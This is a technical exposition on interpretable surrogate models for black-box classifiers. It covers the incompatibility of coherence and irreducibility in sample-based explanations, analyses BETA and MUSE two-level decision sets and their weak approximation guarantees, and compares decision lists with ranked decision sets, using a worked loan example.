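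An explanation here is a set of feature values, such as high income and low debt, that the method gives as a sufficient reason for an input's class. The explanation and the class together form a rule.

### The four requirements

Let *Y* be the sample of inputs, *b*(*x*) the class the black box assigns to input *x*, and *L*(*x*) the set of explanations the method gives for *x*. Each input is a set of feature values, one per feature. The requirements apply to all *x* and *y* in *Y*.

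| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation is part of the input it explains. | $E\subseteq x$ for every $E\in L(x)$ |
| Success | Every sampled input gets an explanation. | $L(x)\neq\emptyset$ |
| Coherence | Explanations for different classes cannot hold together. | If $b(x)\neq b(y)$, then $E\cup F$ is inconsistent for all $E\in L(x)$ and $F\in L(y)$ |
| Irreducibility | Without any one of its conditions, an explanation would also fit a sampled input of another class. | For every $E\in L(x)$ and $\ell\in E$, some $y\in Y$ has $b(y)\neq b(x)$ and $E\setminus\{\ell\}\subseteq y$ |

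A set is inconsistent if it gives one feature two values, such as "I" and "not I". Coherence therefore rules out conflicts on every possible input, including those outside the sample. Irreducibility depends only on the sample, and this mismatch makes the requirements incompatible.

Feasibility, success and coherence together imply that an explanation has no exceptions in the sample. Suppose a sampled input *y* satisfies an explanation of an input from another class. Success means that *y* also has an explanation of its own, and feasibility means that *y* satisfies it. Then *y* satisfies explanations for two classes, which violates coherence.

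Rudin and Shaposhnik's credit rules also meet this condition. So does a rule in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). That rule covers 700 previous cases, and the model predicted all of them to be high-risk. Such rules can still conflict on a new applicant.

### A proof with four applicants

Suppose the analyst has seen the lender's decisions on only four applicants.

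| Applicant | High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Long employment (J) | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 2 | no | yes | no | reject |
| 3 | no | no | yes | reject |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | approve |

An explanation of applicant 1's approval must exclude applicants 2 and 3, whom the black box rejects. Applicant 2 also has low debt and short employment, so the explanation must include high income. High income also excludes applicant 3, so any further condition is unnecessary and the only irreducible explanation is "I".

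An explanation of applicant 3's rejection must exclude applicants 1 and 4. Like applicant 3, applicant 4 has long employment and no high income, so the explanation must include "not D". That condition also excludes applicant 1, so "not D" is the only irreducible explanation.

Someone with a high income but not low debt would satisfy both explanations. No such person is in the sample, but the coherence requirement also applies to people outside it. A method that meets the other three requirements must give exactly these two explanations, so it cannot be coherent.

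The two explanations are the rules of the loan surrogate, "I: approve" and "not D: reject", both of which have exceptions.

Amgoud and colleagues' proof uses three inputs in three classes. It extends an earlier result by Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, who showed in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023) that success and coherence are incompatible for minimal explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves seven more incompatibilities for counterfactual explanations, all involving success.

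According to the theorem, conflict is unavoidable for some samples but not for many others. If the analyst also queries the two unseen inputs with high income but not low debt, every irreducible explanation has two conditions, such as "I and D" for approval or "not D and not J" for rejection. Any two pairs of the three features have at least one feature in common, so an approval rule and a rejection rule always require opposite values of some feature, and no input can satisfy both.

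Amgoud and colleagues show that the other three requirements are compatible with a version of irreducibility that considers the whole input space. Checking an explanation against a sample takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features, but checking it against the whole input space is hard in general.

### Milk and feathers

The zoo data set describes 101 animals by 16 features and sorts them into seven classes. Amgoud and colleagues assume a black box that classifies all 101 correctly. Every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal, so "gives milk" is a minimal explanation for classifying the antelope as a mammal. Every animal with feathers is a bird, so "has feathers" is a minimal explanation for classifying the crow as a bird.

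No animal in the data has both milk and feathers, so these two rules have an overlap count and an ambiguity of 0 on the sample, but they would conflict on an imaginary animal with both. Sixteen features allow at least 65,536 combinations, and the data contain no more than 101 of them. The zoo case is slightly weaker evidence than the four applicants, because an animal may have several minimal explanations and a method might be able to choose ones that do not conflict, whereas applicants 1 and 3 have only one each.

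The analyst can add a constraint that no animal has both milk and feathers. The two rules then no longer conflict on any possible input, and Amgoud and colleagues suggest using constraints in this way. However, someone has to know the constraints, and adding them can create superfluous explanations. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the example of a classifier that assigns the positive class to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. "Pregnant" is then a minimal explanation, but it adds nothing to "woman", because every pregnant person in the example is a woman. They therefore keep only the explanations that no other explanation covers completely. When they compute these from a sample to save time, they again lose the guarantee of coherence.

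### Longer explanations

Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility. They argue for keeping success because of laws on the right to an explanation, and for keeping coherence because explanations need to be correct. They also keep feasibility, since it is part of what they mean by an explanation.

The simplest way to cover every input with consistent explanations is to use each whole input as its own explanation. No input can match two of these explanations, so they never conflict, but the reader learns nothing from them.

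Irrefutable explanations are a less extreme option. The method considers every explanation that has no exceptions in the sample, however long, and keeps those that do not conflict with any explanation for another class. The whole input, used as an explanation, is always kept, so every sampled input has at least one explanation.

To test an explanation *E*, the method goes through the sampled inputs of other classes. For each one, it deletes the feature values that contradict *E* and checks whether all sampled inputs that share the remaining values have the same class as that input. If they do, the remaining values form a rival explanation that conflicts with *E*, so the method rejects *E*. One check per input is enough because every other compatible rival from that input uses only some of the remaining values, so any exception to the full set is also an exception to that rival. The running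 time grows with the square of the sample size and the square of the number of features.

For the four applicants, "I" fails this test. Applicant 3 has no high income, and deleting that value leaves "not D and J", which fits nobody whom the black box approves. The shortest explanations that pass are:

- "I and D: approve" for applicant 1
- "not I and not J: reject" for applicant 2
- "not I and not D: reject" for applicant 3
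- "D and J: approve" for applicant 4

Only applicants 1 and 3 need an extra condition, and all four rules happen to hold for the black box on every input. The rules cover 85 of the original 100 applicants. The other 15, who have a high income but not low debt, have no explanation, because success guarantees one only for sampled inputs.

Irrefutable explanations can be much longer. One for the antelope uses 14 of the 16 features: the animal has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs, produces milk, breathes air, is at least cat-sized, has no feathers, does not lay eggs, and is not airborne, aquatic, venomous or a predator. Deleting any one of these conditions would make the explanation refutable. A reader learns little from such a list about why the black box classifies the antelope as a mammal.

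An irrefutable explanation can still be false. If the analyst had seen only applicants 1 and 2, who differ only in income, the rules "I: approve" and "not I: reject" would both be irrefutable, yet they agree with the black box on only 82 of the 100 applicants. Adding applicants 3 and 4 to the sample makes both rules refutable, so whether an explanation is irrefutable depends on the current sample.

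### Unexplained inputs and tolerated conflicts

A method can also keep its explanations minimal and leave some inputs unexplained. The most cautious version discards every explanation that conflicts with another. Among the four applicants, this removes "I" and "not D", so applicants 1 and 3 get no explanation. When Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier tried this on five data sets, it explained none of the inputs.

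They also tested less cautious methods, which work in three steps:

1. Build every conflict-free set of explanations that is as large as possible, in the sense that adding any other explanation would cause a conflict.
2. Select the best of these sets by some criterion.
3. Keep only the explanations that appear in all the selected sets.

The method explained 40 to 60% of inputs, depending on the data set, when it ranked sets by their number of explanations, and 14 to 96% when it ranked them by the number of inputs they explain. Ranking by explained inputs can do worse because several sets may tie for first place and have little in common. With the four applicants, for example, one set contains "I" and another contains "not D". Each set explains three applicants, and the method drops both explanations.

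Discarding both sides of a conflict can also waste a correct explanation, since only one of the two has to be wrong.

If the method keeps every explanation, conflicts are common. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier generated all minimal explanations from random parts of the input space and counted those that conflicted with no other. When the sample covered half of the input space, at most 3.5% of explanations were free of conflict on any of the five data sets. Even when it covered 94%, the share was 39 to 67%. They acknowledge that real inputs may occupy a small part of the space, so some of these conflicts may concern inputs that never occur. They also use freedom from conflict to measure correctness, but the sample of applicants 1 and 2 shows that this measure is unreliable.

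### Explaining a surrogate that matches the sample

The analyst can avoid having to reconcile explanations afterward by first fitting a readable surrogate that matches the black box on every sampled input, then explaining the surrogate's outputs over the whole input space. These explanations are always coherent, because if explanations for two different classes could apply to the same input, the surrogate would have to assign that input both classes.

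If the analyst records every feature the black box uses, some decision tree matches the black box on every sampled input. Two different inputs differ in at least one feature, so a test on that feature separates them. The analyst adds tests until each sampled input has its own leaf, then labels each leaf with the class the black box gave that input. Separating *m* inputs takes at most *m* − 1 tests. If a feature is missing, two inputs with different classes could have identical records, and no test could separate them.

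For the zoo data, Amgoud and colleagues used ID3, a standard tree-growing algorithm, which tests for milk first because milk separates all mammals from all other animals. The antelope's explanation is "gives milk", and the crow's is "gives no milk and has feathers". These cannot conflict because no animal satisfies both. The crow's explanation contains a condition that the sample does not require, but this is a much smaller drawback than the antelope's 14 conditions.

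A tree that tested for feathers first and then for milk would also separate these classes. It would explain the crow by its feathers alone and the antelope by milk and the absence of feathers. The order of the tests determines how a tree classifies an animal with both feathers and milk, and we cannot tell from the data which order is right. Either of two trees, each with three tests, would likewise fit the four applicants.

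| | Tree that tests income first | Tree that tests debt first |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | I, or both D and J | D together with I or J |
| Explanation for applicant 1 | "I: approve" | "I and D: approve" |
| Explanation for applicant 3 | "not I and not D: reject" | "not D: reject" |
| High income but not low debt | approve | reject |
| Agreement on the 4 sampled applicants | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement on the original 100 | 90 | 95 |

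Both trees match the sample perfectly, and each is internally consistent, but they give applicant 1 different explanations of what the loan depends on. Only further queries could show which tree is closer to the black box.

Amgoud and colleagues say that picking a surrogate is "essentially an arbitrary choice". The loan example has four unsampled inputs, each of which a surrogate could approve or reject, so 16 different surrogates match the sample. All 16 give coherent explanations, so coherence is not evidence of fidelity. One of them agrees with the black box on all eight possible inputs, while another is wrong about all four unsampled inputs.

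This problem extends beyond trees. Amgoud and colleagues prove that any coherent set of explanations that covers the sample without exceptions is also correct for some surrogate that matches the sample. The surrogate gives each input the class of whichever explanations it satisfies. Coherence guarantees that those explanations agree on the class, and inputs that satisfy no explanation can get any class. This surrogate can be written as a decision list with at most one rule for each sampled input. Choosing a coherent set of explanations amounts to choosing outputs for inputs that nobody has checked, even if the analyst never builds a surrogate.

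### Surrogates that make some errors

The theorem concerns explanations with no exceptions in the sample, but most surrogates accept some error. Peng and colleagues, for instance, let a rule have a fixed share of exceptions. Allowing exceptions does not prevent conflicts if everyone must still get an explanation for the black box's actual decision.

Suppose a rule is allowed to be wrong about up to a third of the sampled inputs it covers. "D: approve" then qualifies, because it covers applicants 1, 2 and 4 and is wrong only about applicant 2. But applicant 2 still needs an explanation for being rejected, and any rule that provides one will conflict with "D: approve", because applicant 2 satisfies both. The same conflict arises for every exception to a rule. In the FICO example from the section on coverage, if the roughly 380 exceptions got their own explanations, each would satisfy rules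 for two different classes.

A surrogate can avoid this by giving some inputs the wrong class and explaining that class instead. The rules "I: approve" and "not I: reject" have one condition each, cover every applicant and never conflict. But they reject applicant 4 for lacking a high income, although the black box approves this applicant. By the theorem's standard, applicant 4 has no explanation, because the surrogate explains a decision that the black box did not make.

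The theorem does not establish how much error a surrogate needs. With two classes, assigning everyone the more common class always avoids conflict and is wrong for at most half the sample. For the four applicants, one error is enough. For other samples, the amount needed depends on the black box, and adding a few conditions may be better than accepting any error. "Short" here means only that no condition is superfluous, so an irreducible explanation may still be long.

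The theorem therefore does not rule out a readable surrogate whose rules never conflict. Minimal explanations found over the whole input space are always coherent, and a small tree, unlike the black box, is simple enough for the analyst to find them.

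## Two-level decision sets: penalising overlap while fitting the black box

A learner can allow some conflicts but penalise overlap, weighing it against errors and gaps in coverage. Lakkaraju and Caruana do this in BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), which fits a decision set to the black box's outputs. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents an extended version, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). Lakkaraju and Bastani later adapted MUSE to build the misleading surrogates in their bail study.

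### Rules inside subpopulations

BETA and MUSE produce two-level decision sets. An outer condition names a subpopulation, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and the inner rules describe what the black box does with the people in it. Each rule is a triple (*q*, *s*, *c*), which assigns class *c* to every input that satisfies both the outer condition *q* and the inner condition *s*. The lender's black box could look like this:

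| Outer condition | Inner rules |
|---|---|
| I (high income) | "D: approve", "not D and J: approve", "not D and not J: reject" |
| not I | "D and J: approve", "D and not J: reject", "not D: reject" |

These six rules reproduce the black box exactly, cover every applicant and never overlap. They also show that the lender requires either low debt or long employment from applicants with a high income, and both from everyone else. An ordinary decision set could contain the same six rules, but would have to repeat the income test in each one.

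The user can also choose which features appear in the outer conditions. A doctor might ask how a network treats patients with different exercise and smoking habits, and the learner would build the outer conditions from only those two features. In the loan example, an auditor interested in employment could get one group of rules for applicants who have been employed for a long time and another for everyone else.

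The two-level format does not prevent overlap. Outer conditions such as "smokes" and "is over 50" can apply to the same patient, and so can two inner rules under one outer condition. BETA and MUSE therefore still need a tie-breaking rule, as well as a default.

### Five terms and three limits

BETA scores a rule set *R* on five quantities:

- *pred*(*R*) is the total number of predicates, counting an outer condition again for every rule under it.
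- *feat*(*R*) is the number of features that outer and inner conditions share, summed over all pairs of an outer condition and an inner one.
- *over*(*R*) is the pairwise overlap count.
- *cover*(*R*) is the coverage, expressed as a number of inputs.
- *err*(*R*) is the number of errors, counted separately for each rule and then added up.

It then looks for the rule set that maximizes

$$\lambda_1(P-\text{pred})+\lambda_2(F-\text{feat})+\lambda_3(O-\text{over})+\lambda_4\,\text{cover}+\lambda_5(E-\text{err}).$$

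The weights λ set how much each term matters. The constants *P*, *F*, *O* and *E* are large enough to keep the terms from becoming negative. MUSE also limits the number of rules, the number of predicates in any one condition, and the number of different outer conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues set these limits to 20, 7 and 5 in their experiments.

The two-rule loan surrogate has a coverage of 80, 15 errors and an overlap of 15. The printed formula counts each pair of rules twice, once in each order, which would make the overlap 30. Double counting has the same effect as doubling the weight λ<sub>3</sub>, so it is harmless if the analyst tunes the weights but can change the result otherwise. Suppose all weights are equal and the surrogate contains only "I: approve". Adding "not D: reject" covers 25 more applicants but adds 5 errors and 15 overlaps. Ignoring the terms for predicates and features,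 the score rises by 5 if each pair counts once and falls by 10 if it counts twice.

The next table compares four rule sets on the same simplified score, counting each pair once.

| Rule set | Coverage | Errors | Overlap | Coverage − errors − overlap | Agreement on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I: approve", "not D: reject" | 80 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 87 |
| "I: approve", "not I and not D: reject" | 80 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 82 |
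| "I and D: approve", "not D: reject" | 80 | 5 | 0 | 75 | 87 |
| The six two-level rules | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The second rule set scores 20 points more than the first but agrees with the black box on five fewer applicants. This can happen because *err* counts the errors of individual rules, not those of the surrogate as a whole. In the first rule set, the tie-breaking rule corrects ten of the 15 errors, but the score still includes them. The score leaves out the default's eight errors. MUSE's description of *err* suggests that it counts the whole surrogate's wrong outputs, but the formula is the same as BETA's.

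Counting errors rule by rule also means every conflict lowers the score at least twice, once as an overlap and at least once as an error. Overlap between rules of the same class incurs only the overlap penalty.

BETA does not guarantee the rules described in its introduction, which explain "non-overlapping parts of the feature space". The optimiser can select overlapping rules if they add enough coverage. The penalty also counts only overlap in the data, so rules may still conflict on a new input.

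Zhang and Gionis (2020) measure overlap differently in *Diverse Rule Sets*, the paper that introduced DRS. To get the distance between two rules, they divide the number of inputs that satisfy both rules by the number that satisfy at least one, then subtract the result from 1. For the two loan rules, this distance is 1 − 15/80, or about 0.81. BETA's raw count penalizes an overlap of 15 inputs equally for broad and narrow rules, whereas the same overlap reduces this distance more for narrow rules.

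Reducing overlap tends to require more rules. When Zhang and Gionis raised the distance weight from zero to its highest setting, the number of rules increased on four of five data sets. On a heart data set, it rose from about 22 to 53, and balanced accuracy on the true labels improved from 0.50 to 0.64. The increase was small on most of the others.

### Finding candidate conditions

The optimizer selects conditions from a list that Apriori, a standard data-mining algorithm, produces in advance. Apriori finds all conjunctions of predicates that hold for at least a minimum share of the data, which MUSE sets at 1%. It starts with single predicates and extends only those that meet this minimum. This misses no qualifying conjunctions because adding a predicate can never increase the share of the data that a conjunction covers.

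For income and debt in the loan example, all four single predicates and all four pairs pass the 1% threshold. If the threshold were 20%, "I and not D" would fail, because only 15 applicants satisfy it. A rule could still combine the outer condition "I" with the inner condition "not D", so a complete rule may cover fewer people than the threshold. But a feature value that is rarer than 1% cannot appear in any rule. In the depression data described below, 1% is about 335 people.

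Zhang and Gionis criticize this approach because the number of frequent conditions can grow exponentially and because common conditions often do little to separate the classes. The second problem applies directly to surrogates. Apriori ignores the black box's outputs, so it may select a condition even if the black box treats people who satisfy it like everyone else. DRS instead samples rules that cover many inputs of one class and few of the others, and favors inputs that no earlier rule covers.

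### The local search

Even with a fixed list of candidates, finding the best rule set is NP-hard. BETA therefore uses an approximate search from Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. With *n* candidate rules and *k* limits, it works as follows:

1. Start with the single rule that has the highest score.
2. Delete a rule if this raises the score by a factor of at least 1 + δ/*n*<sup>4</sup>, where δ is a small constant.
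3. Add a new rule if this raises the score by the same factor. To stay within the limits, the search may drop up to one existing rule for each limit.
4. Stop when no such change remains, and put the result aside.
5. Repeat the search on the candidates that no earlier result contains, for a total of *k* + 1 passes, and return the best result.

The minimum improvement keeps the search from making endless tiny changes. In Lee and colleagues' 2009 version, step 3 may also add a rule without dropping any. The pseudocode for BETA and MUSE omits this option, so a search that followed it literally would start with one rule and never reach two. This is presumably a printing error, since the published surrogates contain many rules, but implementations should follow the 2009 version.

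### The one-fifth guarantee

According to Lakkaraju and Caruana, the search is certain to reach about a fifth of the best possible score. The exact fraction is

$$\frac{1}{k+2+1/k+\delta},$$

which is just under 3/16 for three limits. They describe this as the best known guarantee, but *Constrained Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization* (2010) already mentions improvements on Lee and colleagues' factors. The more important question is what a fifth of this particular score is worth.

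Lee and colleagues' theorem requires a score that is never negative, which is why BETA adds the constants. If there are *N* inputs, *K* pairs of an outer and an inner candidate, and at most *W* predicates in a candidate, then

$$P=2WK,\quad F=WK,\quad O=NK^2,\quad E=NK.$$

Suppose the candidates for both outer and inner conditions in the loan example are the four single predicates "I", "not I", "D" and "not D". Then *N* = 100, *K* = 16 and *W* = 1, so the constants are 32, 16, 25,600 and 1,600. With all weights equal to 1, a surrogate with no rules scores 27,248. Rules can improve on this only through coverage, which adds at most 100 points, so the empty rule set has at least 99.6% of the maximum score.

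A very bad surrogate can also meet the guarantee. One example divides the applicants into the four groups by income and debt, and assigns each group the opposite of the class the black box usually gives it. Its four rules agree with the black box on only 13 applicants, yet they score 27,253.

With equal weights, the empty rule set scores at least half the maximum in any example, because coverage can add at most *N* points and the constant *E* alone is at least *N*. For realistic numbers of candidates, it scores almost the maximum. With 100 candidates at each level, coverage could raise the score by at most about one part in 100 million. Unequal weights could in principle make the guarantee meaningful, but they would have to be extreme. In the loan example, coverage would need at least 69 times the weight of errors, even if the other three weights were zero.

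BETA may still find good rules, because the constants cancel when the search compares rule sets and so do not affect which is better. But the guarantee provides no useful assurance, so only experiments can show how good BETA's surrogates are. A guarantee for DRS is more informative, because an empty rule set scores 0 there. Zhang and Gionis prove that their algorithm achieves at least half the best score possible with the rules it has sampled.

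### Two gaps in the proof

The theorem also requires each limit to be a matroid, which means that every subset of a permitted set is permitted, and that if one permitted set is smaller than another, some element found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. A cap on the number of rules meets both requirements. So does a cap on predicates per condition, because it only removes candidates from the list.

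The cap on outer conditions does not satisfy the matroid exchange property, which requires that any permitted set can be extended with some rule from any larger permitted set. Suppose the cap is one. One permitted set contains a single rule under "I", and another contains two rules under "not I". Adding either of the two rules to the smaller set would give it two outer conditions, which the cap forbids.

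Lee and colleagues' proof depends on this property because it assumes that the search can add any rule from a better set by dropping at most one existing rule per limit. With a cap on outer conditions, the search may have to drop every rule under one outer condition to make room for a single rule under another.

For example, suppose the cap is one and the search has found the rules "D: approve" and "not D: reject" under "I". They cover 55 applicants with 5 errors and 4 predicates, so they score 46 points more than the empty rule set. The rules "I: approve" and "not I: reject" under "D" would cover 60 applicants with 8 errors and 4 predicates, and score 48 points more than the empty set. The search cannot move from the first pair to the second, because it would have to remove both existing rules before adding either new one. A later pass might still find the better pair, but the proof no longer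 guarantees a good result.

The term for shared features is also a problem because the theorem requires a submodular score, which means that adding a rule to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. Suppose a rule set contains only "if D: if I, approve". Adding "if I: if not J, reject" creates the outer condition "I", which shares a feature with the existing inner condition and lowers the score by one point. If the set also contained "if I: if J, approve", the outer condition "I" would already be there, and adding the same rule would not change this term. On this term, the rule therefore helps the larger set more, which violates submodularity.

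MUSE fixes none of these problems and uses the same constants and limits. Its appendix checks the matroid property for the limit on the number of rules and states that the other two limits are similar. Lakkaraju and Bastani repeat the claim in their trust study.

Both gaps in the proof have simple remedies. Counting shared features only within each rule would make that term additive and therefore submodular. An analyst could handle the cap on outer conditions by fixing the permitted ones in advance and running the search once for every possible choice. Removing overlong candidates would then leave only the cap on the number of rules, for which Lee and colleagues' fraction rises to about a quarter. Choosing five outer conditions from 100 gives about 75 million possibilities, far too many to search. But if the user asks only about exercise and smoking, as yes/no features, there are eight outer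 conditions and 56 ways to choose five. The large constants would still make the resulting guarantee nearly uninformative.

### Results on the depression data

Lakkaraju and Caruana tested BETA on records from an online health portal. The records contain the medical history, symptoms and demographic details of 33,458 people, each labeled as depressed or healthy. The black box was a five-layer neural network. They compared BETA with IDS, which learns ordinary decision sets, with Bayesian decision lists, and with versions of LIME.

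With five outer conditions, BETA reached about 85% agreement, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models to do as well. BETA also reached about 85% with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. The MUSE paper reports 80% for what appears to be the same comparison.

The two-level format seems mainly to save predicates. When Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted agreement against the number of rules instead, MUSE and IDS had the best results. The new format also did not reduce overlap compared with IDS, which penalizes overlap too. The rule sets from both MUSE and IDS had 1 to 2% overlap and 95 to 98% coverage. Ten predicates per rule is also a lot to read, since 20 such rules would contain 200 predicates by BETA's count.

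The figures for coverage and agreement partly reflect how Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the weights. All five weights start at 100, and the procedure lowers them one at a time, checking the result on 5% of the data. It stops when coverage falls below 95%, more than 5% of inputs satisfy several rules, or agreement no longer exceeds 85%. The results show that a rule set can meet all three targets at once on these data, but not that the objective leads to high coverage and low overlap when the weights are different.

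An agreement rate of 85% means that about 5,000 of the 33,458 people get a different label from the network's. As with the loan surrogate, how good this rate is depends on how often the network gives the more common label.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested MUSE on records of 86,152 defendants and 21,713 high school students, with black boxes that included boosted trees and a support vector machine, and report similar results. In another experiment, they picked features of interest at random to imitate user requests. They compared MUSE with IDS and Bayesian decision lists, which they ran separately on the data for each combination of the chosen features' values. Over 100 runs, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than IDS and 38% fewer than the decision lists at the same fidelity. The comparison favors MUSE because it can select which subpopulations to separate, while the other methods had to describe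 every combination, which would mean 32 separate rule sets for five yes/no features.

All these agreement rates describe people similar to those in the data used to build the surrogate. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) tested surrogates on a different population, for example patients from another county. Its new method, ROPE, lost much less fidelity than MUSE when the population changed, and matched or exceeded MUSE's fidelity on the original population.

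ROPE minimises the surrogate's error under the most damaging small change to a few features of each input. If the outputs are numbers and this worst-case error is at most ε on average, then a small change to any one feature moves the surrogate's output and the black box's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. MUSE's objective does not provide this bound, because it counts errors only on the original records. It could not distinguish the surrogate that uses savings accounts from the one that uses employment, since they agree on every applicant. ROPE could distinguish them if the permitted changes were large enough to turn a "yes" into a "no".

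### How well people could use the rules

Lakkaraju and Caruana also recruited 33 people for an online study. Each participant saw a surrogate of the depression network from one of three randomly chosen methods and answered five questions about it. One question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether the participant could be certain that she would be labeled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true.

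Another 11 people answered the same questions using an interactive version of BETA. For each question, they saw a surrogate whose outer conditions used the features in that question. The third column of the table assumes 11 people, and therefore 55 answers, per method.

| Surrogate | Correct answers | Approximate number out of 55 | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 52 | 160.1 seconds |
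| Decision set (IDS) | 89.2% | 49 | 231.1 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 46 | 368.5 seconds |
| BETA, interactive | 98.3% | 54 | 78.3 seconds |

The difference in accuracy between BETA and ordinary decision sets is about three answers. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin on that difference would be roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The 95% interval for the comparison with decision lists also just includes zero. Each person gave five answers, and someone who misreads one rule may misread others, so the real margins are probably wider.

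The differences in time are more convincing, especially for decision lists, where a reader has to keep earlier rules in mind. It is hard to say how convincing without the spread of individual times. With 11 people per group, the 71-second gap between BETA and decision sets would be statistically significant if people's average times had a standard deviation below about 80 seconds. The 208-second gap between BETA and decision lists would be significant with a standard deviation below about 230 seconds.

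The interactive result is harder to interpret because these 11 people were a separate group and the researchers chose the features for them. The result shows that people answer faster when the surrogate is organized around the question, but not whether they would choose useful features themselves, which may be the hardest part of an audit.

The MUSE paper reports the same participant numbers and results, to the decimal, so this appears to be one study published twice, not a replication. The paper adds a survey in which all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME for answering such questions. A unanimous result from 12 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true preference rate as low as about 74%. The questions also concerned whole subpopulations, which LIME's local models are not designed to describe.

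Lakkaraju and Caruana marked the answers against the surrogate's rules, not the network's predictions. Someone could therefore answer all five questions correctly and still be wrong about what the network does. The surrogate agrees with the network on about 85% of patients, so a reader who follows it perfectly will mispredict the network's label for roughly one patient in seven.

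## Decision lists: avoiding overlap by ordering the rules

BETA keeps overlap low by penalizing it, but it still needs a tie-breaking rule for inputs where rules conflict. In a decision list, the order of the rules settles every conflict in advance. The loan surrogate can be written as the list "if not D: reject; else if I: approve; else reject". This list makes the same decisions as the decision set, so it also agrees with the black box on 87 of the 100 applicants.

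### The region a listed rule governs

A rule in a list decides only the inputs that no earlier rule has decided. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is the region of rule *i*, meaning all inputs that satisfy its printed condition, its effective region is

$$E_i=C_i\setminus(C_1\cup\dots\cup C_{i-1}).$$

In a decision list, a rule's effective region contains the inputs that satisfy its condition and none of the earlier rules' conditions. These regions never overlap, and together with the inputs left for the final "else" they partition the input space.

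In the loan list, 55 applicants satisfy "I", but the first rule rejects 15 of them for not having low debt. Only the other 40 reach the second rule, so its effective condition is "I and D". The table compares this list with one that swaps the first two rules.

| List | Rule | Satisfy the condition | Reach the rule and satisfy it | Black box agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "not D: reject" | 40 | 40 | 35 |
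| | "I: approve" | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| | else reject | – | 20 | 12 |
| Swapped | "I: approve" | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| | "not D: reject" | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| | else reject | – | 20 | 12 |

The swapped list approves the 15 applicants who satisfy both conditions, which lowers agreement from 87 to 82. The swap also makes "not D: reject" unnecessary, because the final "else" would reject the same 25 people.

A rule's fidelity thus depends on its position. In the original list, "I: approve" is correct for everyone who reaches it, but it would be wrong for ten people if a reader applied it to everyone with a high income. An analyst who prints a fidelity figure beside each rule should also print the rule's effective condition.

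A rule's effective condition can be much longer than its printed one. In an example from medical records in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), the third rule of a decision list predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a certain level. However, the rule applies only to patients who are neither at risk of depression nor smokers with a respiratory illness, because earlier rules assign those patients other diagnoses. A condition with several predicates fails if any one of them fails, so its negation is an "or", and the effective region need not be a box.

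To explain a single output, a reader can ignore earlier rules that assign the same class. For example, the final "else" of the loan list rejects applicants who satisfy "D and not I", but "not I" alone is enough to explain the rejection because the list rejects everyone without a high income.

### Ranked decision sets are lists

Many decision sets break ties by ranking the rules once, for example by accuracy, and applying the highest-ranked rule that matches. Such a set computes the same function as a decision list with the same rules in ranked order and the same default.

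To prove this, take any input. If no rule applies, both models give the default. Otherwise, let *r* be the highest-ranked rule that applies. The decision set uses *r*, and so does the list, because it tries the rules in ranked order and none before *r* applies. Conversely, every list is a decision set that resolves overlaps by using the earliest rule that applies.

The proof requires a ranking that is the same for every input and breaks ties in a fixed order. BETA, CFIRE, DRS and IDS all rank their rules by a fixed score, so their decision sets are lists in this sense. For the two loan rules, ranking by accuracy or by F1 determines whether the result is the original list or the swapped one.

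*No silver bullet* observes that conflicting rules alone do not define a classification function, so the ranking is part of the model. In Yang and van Leeuwen's example, a model predicts flu for a patient with a fever, but a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery for anyone with blood in the stool. The fever explains the prediction only because the patient has no blood in the stool, a condition that does not appear in the flu rule. Printing the rules in ranked order would at least show the reader which ones take precedence, without changing any output.

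A majority vote, unlike a decision list, does not rank the rules. Suppose the rules are "I: approve", "J: approve" and "not D: reject", and the surrogate rejects in a tie or when no rule applies. This decision set reproduces the lender's black box on all eight possible inputs, but no ordering of the same three rules does. A list would have to put "not D: reject" before "I: approve" to reject someone who has only a high income, and before "J: approve" to reject someone who has only long employment. It would then reject someone with a high income and long employment but not low debt, whom the black box approves. However, voting requires the reader to count votes, since one applicable rule may not determine the output.

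### Zero overlap and full coverage by design

Lakkaraju and Caruana say that decision lists achieve zero overlap and full coverage by design, and Lakkaraju and colleagues repeat this in the MUSE paper. Both scores depend on what one counts as overlap and coverage.

The decision list has zero overlap only when overlap is measured on effective regions. The printed conditions of the loan list overlap on the same 15 applicants as those of the decision set. If effective regions are used for the list, they should also be used for the equivalent ranked set, which would then have no overlap either. The list's real advantage is that a reader can see which rule applies when several match.

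A decision list has full coverage because its final "else" counts as a rule, although the "else" explains no more than a decision set's default does. Each loan surrogate covers 80 of the 100 applicants if we count neither the "else" nor the default as a rule, and all 100 if we count both.

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the stricter convention and counted inputs that reach the final "else" as uncovered. On the medical data, Bayesian decision lists left 18% of patients uncovered and CBA, another list method, left 14%, slightly more than the 13% left uncovered by the decision set from IDS.

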